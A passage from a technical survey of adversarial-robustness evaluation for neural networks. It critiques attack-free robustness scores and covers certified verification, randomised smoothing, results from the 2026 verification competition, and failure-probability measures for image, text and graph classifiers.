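Here m is the margin between the two scores and p is the probability of the chosen label. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the network's confidence increases. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage over a plain slope because the norm then reflects uncertainty as well as geometry. They interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable region.

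Confidence can change without any change in robustness, though. In the network with m = 9, doubling the last layer's weights and biases leaves every label and adversarial example unchanged, but p(1 − p) drops from about 0.00012 to 0.000000015. The squared slope rises only fourfold, so the norm falls by a factor of about 2,000, which would count as a large gain in robustness. The Lipschitz bound avoids this problem because the margin and the slope both double, so their ratio stays the same.

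Zhang and colleagues tested the norm by comparing it with the success rates of two attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, each run for 20 steps on samples of 500 images. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks they trained on examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second column gives the norm's average over images, and the third gives the average of its inverse, so a higher figure in the third column should mean more robustness.

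| Network | Mean norm | Mean inverse norm | Success of Carlini and Wagner's attack | Success of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The mean norm ranks ViT-B-16 as the second most robust network, but PGD fooled it more often than any other. The mean inverse matches the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack but differs from the mean norm on ViT-B-16 and ResNet18, although both averages are computed from the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks were trained against a different attack. That is a weak reason, since a measure of robustness should be informative about attacks that were not used in training.

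The mean Fisher norm ranks the networks in the same order as CLEVER. But the version of CLEVER in this comparison takes the largest gradient among only 100 points sampled within 0.1 of each image, with no extreme value fit, so it is close to a plain gradient at the image. The Fisher norm is also computed from gradients at the image, so the agreement adds little evidence. Zhang and colleagues present their score as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, and say it still needs to be tested on the strongest RobustBench models.

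### Neuron changes and class separation

The neuron coverage change rate in *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) compares the outputs of a network's neurons before and after the evaluator adds a little random noise to the image. Smaller changes are supposed to indicate a more robust network.

Testing with random noise measures a model's typical response to small changes, but an attacker looks for the change that causes the worst response. In a linear classifier with 784 weights of equal size w, changing every pixel by ε in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 28εw, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who chooses every direction can shift it by 784εw. In tests by Pu and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 93.49% accuracy under random noise but had 0% under PGD.

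The outputs of hidden neurons also have no fixed scale. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the weights that follow by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes that layer's outputs, and their response to noise, ten times as large. Unless the score corrects for scale, it can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function.

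For each of two datasets, the validation used one network with ordinary training and two trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies under PGD were 0%, 47.19% and 47.32%. The score clearly separated the first network from the other two and rated the third as slightly more robust than the second. The experiment shows that the score can distinguish networks trained against PGD from ordinarily trained ones, but it did not test how the score would rank networks whose robustness came from something else.

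Pu and colleagues also use neuron changes to detect adversarial examples. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a detector trained on PGD examples scored 0.99 on PGD examples but 0.90 on those from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels a lot (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They attribute the difference to the noise they use, which is spread over the whole image. So the method detects one kind of change better than another, even though its definition doesn't include an attack.

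*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure that uses only unaltered images. It finds the centre of each class among the features that the network computes just before its output layer. For each pair of classes, it adds the average distance of each class's images from their own centre, then subtracts the distance between the two centres. Tight, well-separated classes get a low value, which is supposed to mean high robustness.

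ROBY uses only unaltered images, so it does not define a set of allowed perturbations. Its l2 and l-infinity versions differ in how they measure distances between features, and neither limits how far an attacker may change the input. Two networks that produce the same features for every test image would get the same ROBY value, even if they behaved quite differently on slightly altered images.

Chen and colleagues call the success rate of PGD their "gold standard". Over ten ordinary networks on each of three datasets, ROBY's correlation with it was between 0.89 and 0.98, at about 1% of the computing time. ROBY is impressive at predicting PGD's success on ordinary networks, but its results for networks trained against PGD are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, this training changed ResNet50's ROBY score only from 0.4138 to 0.4133, and it made MobileNetV2's slightly worse. An ordinary ResNet101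 had a far better score, 0.2088, than the adversarially trained ResNet50. Adversarial training normally changes robustness to PGD more than any choice of architecture does, so a useful score should change clearly with it.

### Validating a score with the attacks it should replace

These scores are computed without running an attack, but they are often validated by comparing them with one. If the comparison is with PGD's success rate, it can show at best that a score is as accurate as PGD. Where PGD misses adversarial examples, a score that agrees with it perfectly is also wrong, and the high correlation can be mistaken for evidence that the score is right.

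In Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments, the network trained on l-infinity changes looked slightly more robust under l2 PGD than the one trained on l2 changes, but the full set of l2 attacks fooled the l-infinity network on most images. A score that matched PGD exactly would therefore have ranked the far weaker network higher. The same error could occur with any score built from gradients, because the flat regions that stop PGD also make a network look insensitive. Correlations over ordinary networks don't reveal the problem, because PGD works well on those networks.

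A successful attack can show that a claimed lower bound is too high, whichever algorithm found the example, but a failed attack cannot confirm that a high score is right. Successful attacks revealed CLEVER's failures on Inception-v3. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* also compares its slopes with failure rates under PGD, but its bound is proven and would still be valid if the two had disagreed.

A more demanding test would include networks known to mask their gradients, where a good score should agree with the results of gradient-free attacks. It would also include small networks on which an exact solver can compute the minimum distortion, and the score's developers would have to fix its settings before seeing the answers. Such tests could show whether a score is right when it differs from PGD.

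The circularity disappears if a score is meant only to predict how well attacks will do. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts CLEVER's second-order version to attacks that make a detector miss people. It presents the resulting score, Quad-CLEVER, as a forecast of the relative computing effort that several attack algorithms will need, not as a certified distance. Running the attacks is the right way to check such a forecast.

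## Certified lower bounds

With a proven upper bound on a network's slope, the margin calculation gives a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's prediction on a given input, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. If f_j is the score of label j and y is the correct label, the prover has to show that

min over δ ∈ S and j ≠ y of [f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ)] > 0

A verifier is a program that produces certificates. It is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some robust inputs without a proof.

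### Exact verification

If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off (returning zero), a ReLU network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can find its lowest margin. But n units that could be on or off have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Exact solvers like that of Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1, and rule out many patterns at once. Units that stay on or stay off under every allowed perturbation need no such variable, so smaller perturbation limits make the problem easier.

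One set of test networks shows why no known method is fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that each encode a logic formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its outputs reach a target only if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and make the formula true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network can reach its target would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

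According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods had not yet scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation is much faster. It computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, layer by layer, starting from the range of allowed inputs. Take a network with one input x, which starts at 0 and which an attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units and a margin m:

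h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1]. The lowest margin these intervals permit is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the method cannot certify the input. Yet the network is robust, because h₁ + h₂ equals |x|, which is at most 1, and the margin therefore never falls below 0.5. The intervals do not capture that both units depend on the same x and cannot both equal 1. Such information is lost again in every layer, so the intervals usually become looser as a network gets deeper.

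Linear bounds keep some of that information. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so m ≥ 0.5, which is exact here. In larger networks, straight lines cannot follow all the corners, so these bounds also become loose.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight. Certified training adds an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from intervals, to the training objective. Recent methods combine this bound with the loss on adversarial examples. Intervals give the loosest of the common bounds, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with tighter linear bounds has consistently produced worse networks. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and harder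 to optimise.

### Branch-and-bound verifiers and the 2026 competition

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem. In the example, if x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so plain intervals give m ≥ 0.5. The case where x is at most 0 works the same way, and the two cases together prove robustness. A branch-and-bound verifier keeps splitting on inputs or on the states of individual ReLUs until it finds a positive bound for every part, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially.

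The best verifiers of 2026 combine this splitting with linear bounds computed on a graphics card. The competition's organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost, awarding 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deducting 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points.

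The competition also tested PGD, because one entry, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples only with PGD. The table compares SuperSimple's results with α,β-CROWN's on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 38 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
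| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 35 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 | 45 | 0 |

PGD missed no counterexamples on the sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN settled every case. It missed nine counterexamples out of 47 on the aircraft networks. It found none of the counterexamples in SoundnessBench, an artificial benchmark designed to hide them from PGD. The image results are less conclusive, because α,β-CROWN left 40 of the CIFAR-100 cases unsettled and some of those may have counterexamples that both tools missed.

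These solve rates are not certified accuracies, because a counterexample also counts as a solved case and several image benchmarks exclude the images that were easiest to certify.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier g from any base classifier f, without analysing the network. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

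Suppose there are two labels and f gives the winning one with probability p. Then no change of l2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. With more labels, the same formula gives a valid radius as long as p is above one half.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from a change δ. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with the same p, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its probability of giving the winning label is

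Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers this from 90% to about 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, so the flat regions and jumps that stop gradient attacks cannot invalidate it. It is also tight, meaning that no larger l2 radius can be proved if only p is known about f.

The l2 radius is much smaller when converted to l-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of l-infinity size t can have an l2 size of t√3072, or about 55t. The radius of 0.64 therefore covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.012, or 3/255. On ImageNet, smoothing achieved 49% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. For 224 × 224 images, that radius covers l-infinity changes only up to a third of one 8-bit colour level.

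The guarantee applies to g, the vote, so a developer who deploys f alone to save time loses it. It also holds only up to an error probability that the evaluator chooses, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance per image that the radius was too large. Over 10,000 test images, this could mean up to ten false certificates on average. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if f returns the same label for every input, 100,000 copies give a lower bound on p of 0.99993, and therefore a radius of about 3.8σ.

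Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Ordinary predictions need fewer copies than certification, but g gives no answer when the vote is too close. This happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie, without having to cause a wrong label.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

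The table compares the two kinds of accuracy for l-infinity changes of the same size. AD-CERT, a method by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, trains a "teacher" network against PGD, then trains a "student" of the same design on interval bounds and the teacher's outputs. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, except the RobustBench leader's, which is its best known robust accuracy.

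| Dataset and limit | Network | Original images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, May 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | not certified |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
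| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Competition network | 83.54% | not given | 66.04% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

SortNet, an earlier design, still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its layers cannot increase the l-infinity distance between two inputs, so a change of 8/255 moves each score by at most 8/255. An image is therefore certified whenever its top score leads the next by more than 16/255. Checking this takes only one run of the network because the bound is built into the design. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255.

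The RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack is 33 points higher than SortNet's certified accuracy, but the two figures come from different networks, so the difference does not measure how loose the proofs are. SortNet classifies only 54.84% of the original images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that.

Within a single network, the gap between the two accuracies includes both robust images that the verifier failed to certify and vulnerable images on which the attack failed, and the accuracies alone don't show how many there are of each. The teacher's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The researchers tried to certify only ten images for the teacher, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. This is evidence that the network is hard to verify, but little evidence of how easy it is to fool. The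 student's true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one point.

A certificate can prove that one network is more robust than another. On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is more robust on these test images whatever attack anyone finds later. At 8/255, neither SortNet nor the RobustBench leader has a proven advantage over the other. An attack would have to fool the leader on another third of all images to bring it down to SortNet's level, which seems unlikely after the testing the leader has had.

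Certified accuracy can mislead when the verifier times out on many images. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a perturbation limit of 2/255. The verifier certified 66.04% of images for the narrower network and timed out on 6.58%, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, so the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may be the more robust of the two.

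### What certificates cost

Training the student for certificates at 8/255 lowered its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images by almost 20 points. Progress at this limit has nearly stopped. Plain interval training reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28%, only about half a point below AD-CERT. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several old and new methods and also found only small differences between them at 8/255.

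Researchers commonly tune certified training on the test images themselves. In experiments that tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse. The proof for each image still holds, but the published percentages are too high for new images.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying networks trained with one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours on networks trained with another. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks ranked best.

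According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in slope limits, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Size is also less of an obstacle for these networks than for exact solvers, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to billions of parameters. In its comparison of CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra images, the highest certified accuracy is still only 49.0% at an l2 limit of 108/255 (0.42). The best known accuracy under attack is 84.97%, even at the larger limit of 0.5.

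α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 competition cases for VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. But some of those cases let the attacker change only a single pixel, so the result does not show that verifiers can handle ordinary perturbation sets on networks of this size.

### Other norms, rotations and camera movements

A certificate covers only its own perturbation set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces BRONet, which has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 limit of 36/255. Under an l-infinity attack at 8/255, its accuracy is 21.0%. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.65/255, less than the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image.

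To certify a network against several norms, an evaluator can run a separate proof for each norm and count only the images for which every proof succeeds. This gives a lower bound on union accuracy, but the bound will be low if the network became more robust in one norm by becoming less robust in another. Smoothing can target other norms by using different noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses uniform noise to certify l1 changes on CIFAR-10, and reports a certified accuracy of 77.0% at a radius of 3 on a Raspberry Pi.

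Smoothing also extends to image transformations, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites several methods for them. For rotations, the classifier can vote over copies of the image rotated by random angles. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the copies get the same label, the formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. Rotating a digital image requires estimating new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so two small rotations do not exactly equal one larger rotation, and the proof has to account for the difference.

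Verifiers can certify robustness to a camera movement by computing the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. The movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The pixel ranges also include many images that no camera position would produce, so some of the counterexamples may not be real views.

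### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If a network's margin were this result minus 0.5, its label would depend on the order of operations, which can differ between hardware or software.

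Attackers can exploit floating-point error in verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims about a trained network. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give false certificates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers prove statements about an idealised full-precision model when they should prove them about the deployed network. A verifier can account for rounding by making its bounds slightly looser, and PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in the competition, does so on ordinary processors.

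To address a related problem, the competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 to require counterexamples to lie exactly within the perturbation set. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside it, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same case. The organisers still check counterexamples by running the network on one fixed version of the software, and the result could differ in another setup for inputs very close to the decision boundary.

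Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or unsupported counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. Such errors can be hard to detect. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's proofs may all be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples, which would have exposed false proofs.

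One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, more reliable program can check it. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues work on this approach in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026). The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Language models

α,β-CROWN completely solved the safeNLP text benchmark, but the proofs leave out the language model. That model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A small classifier with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their 30-number codes. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A rewording that the designers did not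 generate can fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Smoothing can extend to the language model because it needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against synonym substitutions by classifying many altered versions of a prompt. According to the paper, earlier methods of this kind gave loose bounds and needed too much computation. To tighten the bounds, CluCERT discards altered versions whose meaning has drifted. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies only against random changes to a prompt, which is a weaker guarantee than the certificates for images.

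These methods suit tasks with a fixed set of answers, where a proof can show that one label keeps the highest score. A model that writes free text has no single margin to bound. For models that also take images, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to certify the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, but that certifying the whole system "remains challenging". It would require proving that the language model responds acceptably to every point in the region the encoder's output could reach, even if another proof had already bounded that region for every allowed change to the picture.

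## Measures based on the probability of failure

A verifier does not certify an input if any allowed change makes the network fail, whether that is one change in a billion or half of them. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed distinguishing such cases by measuring how often a randomly chosen change makes the network fail. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose manufacturer cannot make the network perfectly robust but must still decide whether it is safe enough to deploy.

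### Failure probability

The measure requires a distribution p over changed versions of an input, and a function s that is zero or higher when the network fails. For a classifier with scores z and a correct label c, that function is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)]

and the failure probability is

I = P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from p.

Probabilistic robustness is 1 − I, the probability that the prediction stays correct after a random change to the input, drawn from p. If p is uniform over an l-infinity ball, I is the share of the ball's volume in which the network is wrong. The definition doesn't involve an attack, so the measure is attack-agnostic, but it depends on p.

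The simplest way to estimate I is to draw many samples and count the failures. For a typical relative error of 10%, this takes about 100/I samples, or 100 million if I is one in a million. If N samples contain no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that I is below about 3/N.

### Estimating very rare failures

Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

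1. Draw 10,000 changed inputs from p and compute s for each.
2. Find the value of s that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below that value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the required value reaches zero.

The estimate of I is the product of the shares of inputs kept in each round and the share of the final set that fools the network. With five rounds that each keep a tenth of the inputs and a final share of 30%, I is about 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

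Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, splitting needs one more round, or about ten million more runs of the network, while plain sampling needs ten times as many runs. For a probability of one in a million, the saving is small, about 50 million runs instead of 100 million. For a probability of 10⁻²⁰, splitting needs about 200 million runs and plain sampling about 10²².

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 of these and returned zero for the other 328, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and missed eight violations, even with ten billion samples. Splitting also ran on a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen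 minutes.

A positive estimate comes with an input that fools the network, which anyone can check. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence. The method would never finish on a network that cannot fail, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a threshold. In one MNIST experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. On MNIST, a cube of adversarial examples with sides 72% as long as the ball's would fill only about 10⁻¹¹² of the ball's volume, so the method could return zero even if such a cube existed.

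The samples can also gather around a local maximum where s is below zero and miss failures elsewhere, much as PGD can get stuck at a local maximum. If s is flat and then jumps, splitting has no intermediate levels to use and does no better than plain sampling. Some defences that mask gradients could therefore make this measure misleading too, although it uses no gradients.

### Why a rare failure can still be a security problem

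Suppose that one millionth of the allowed region fools the model. An evaluator who tests 10,000 random samples then has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99%, chance of seeing no failures. An attacker needs only one such point and can use gradients or the model's scores to look for it. Even an attacker who guesses at random has a 95% chance of finding one within three million tries, and can then use the same adversarial example against every copy of the model.

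For a linear classifier with weight vector w and d inputs, the worst change of l2 size R lowers the margin by R‖w‖, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by only R‖w‖/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the worst change is about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is at an l2 distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with a typical l2 norm of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1/55 in every direction, including that of the nearest boundary point, so crossing the boundary in that direction takes a deviation of almost 28 standard deviations. The probability of this is below 10⁻¹⁶⁸, yet an attacker can cross with a change half the size of the noise. To fool the classifier even 1% of the time, the noise would have to be about 24 times as large as the attacker's change.

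Randomised smoothing does get a worst-case guarantee from Gaussian noise, but only for a new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

Some researchers train networks to have a low failure probability. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a "distance" distribution, which covers images near the original, and a "victim" distribution, which favours images with a high loss. Their appendix shows that the expression reduces to an average loss, so the bound is equivalent to

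probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − E[loss under random changes] / ℓ

where ℓ is the lowest loss that any misclassified image can have. For cross-entropy, ℓ is at least about 0.69, so this is the same guarantee as the one from Mądry and colleagues' ρ, with the average loss in place of the maximum. The bound is too weak for rare failures: to guarantee a failure probability of one in a million, the average loss would have to be below 0.0000007.

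Training on randomly perturbed images would lower this average directly, but Zhang and colleagues note that networks trained this way in earlier work had almost no worst-case robustness. Their method instead starts from a random image and takes 100 noisy gradient steps that raise the loss while pulling the image towards the original. They then train the network on the result, weighting each example in proportion to exp(−0.001 × loss), so an example with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of one with no loss. In practice, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training on a different kind of example.

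The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. MART is an earlier form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Training | Original images | PGD, 8/255 | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
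| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| MART | 78.56% | 51.30% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The network trained on FGSM examples resists 88.88% of random changes at the smaller scale, but PGD fools it on practically every image. Compared with PGD training, the new method raises probabilistic robustness by 0.3 points at the smaller scale and 3.6 points at the larger one, but lowers accuracy under PGD by 13 points. The new method has the highest probabilistic robustness of the methods tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

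These probabilities are coarse because Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 random changes per image, too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. They then averaged over images, so a figure of 95% could mean that every image fails 5% of the time or that one image in twenty always fails. The figures also exceed the accuracy on original images, so they apparently leave out images that the network misclassifies without any change.

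Removing the weights reduced one CIFAR-100 network's probabilistic robustness at the larger scale from 67.12% to 63.98%. This drop is surprisingly large because the weights are almost equal, and some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. Training takes about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on one modern graphics card, or nearly 12 hours for the full 100 passes.

### Expected robustness for graph networks

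Graph neural networks classify items using both their features and the links between them, for example sorting scientific papers by subject from their words and citations. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) defined a failure probability for these models in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, which Abbahaddou (2025) develops further in the thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*. A model's vulnerability is the probability that its output moves by more than a threshold σ between a graph drawn from the data and a changed version drawn from all those within a distance ε. The model has expected robustness at level γ if its vulnerability is at most γ.

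For changes to the features in a graph convolutional network, a common type, they prove that the vulnerability is at most

γ = K · ε/σ

where K is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices and a term for how widely the links spread a change. The proof first shows that no allowed change can move the output by more than Kε, and then converts this into a probability with Markov's inequality. The second step adds no information. If Kε is below σ, no allowed change can move the output past the threshold, so the true vulnerability is zero. If Kε is σ or more, γ is at least 1, and every probability is at most 1. The theorem is really a worst-case bound expressed as a probability.

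It does suggest that keeping K small is a sensible defence. GCORN, a network by Abbahaddou and colleagues, does this by keeping its weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they do not stretch their inputs. On Cora, a citation dataset, it raised accuracy from 41.7% to 57.6% under strong random noise and from 54.1% to 71.1% under a gradient attack on the features. The extra computation does not grow with the size of the graph. To estimate vulnerability, Abbahaddou and colleagues sample changed graphs at random. This works for any architecture, but as with other sampling methods, rare failures are hard to estimate this way.

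Abbahaddou and colleagues also state that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. They reason that the worst-case examples are part of the neighbourhood, so the probability of drawing one cannot exceed the probability of drawing any failure. That is true, but an attacker does not draw at random. If one millionth of the neighbourhood fools the model, the vulnerability is one in a million, yet a capable attacker succeeds every time. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) uses a similar average-case definition and likewise argues that a bound on the average gives some insight into the worst case.

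### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023) average over images instead of over changes. Their *GREAT Score* is meant to be a lower bound on a classifier's average minimum distortion in l2, over all the images that a generative model can produce. For each generated image with label c, the classifier returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for every label, and the local score is

g = √(π/2) · max(f_c − highest other confidence, 0)

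If the classifier's confidence is 0.8 in the correct label and 0.1 in the next most likely one, g is 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88. GREAT Score is the mean of g over the generated images. Computing it requires one run of the classifier per image and no gradients. On CIFAR-10 this took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues describe g as a certified bound, but the output at one point does not limit how fast the output changes nearby. If the confidences come from softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities, then scaling up the last layer raises g to nearly 1.25 for every correctly classified image without removing any adversarial examples.

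The proof misapplies a theorem that limits how much a function's average over Gaussian noise can change when the noise shifts. In GREAT Score, the noise is the random input from which the generative model makes an image, but the attacker changes the finished image. The proof also applies the same change to every image, although an attacker could choose a different change for each.

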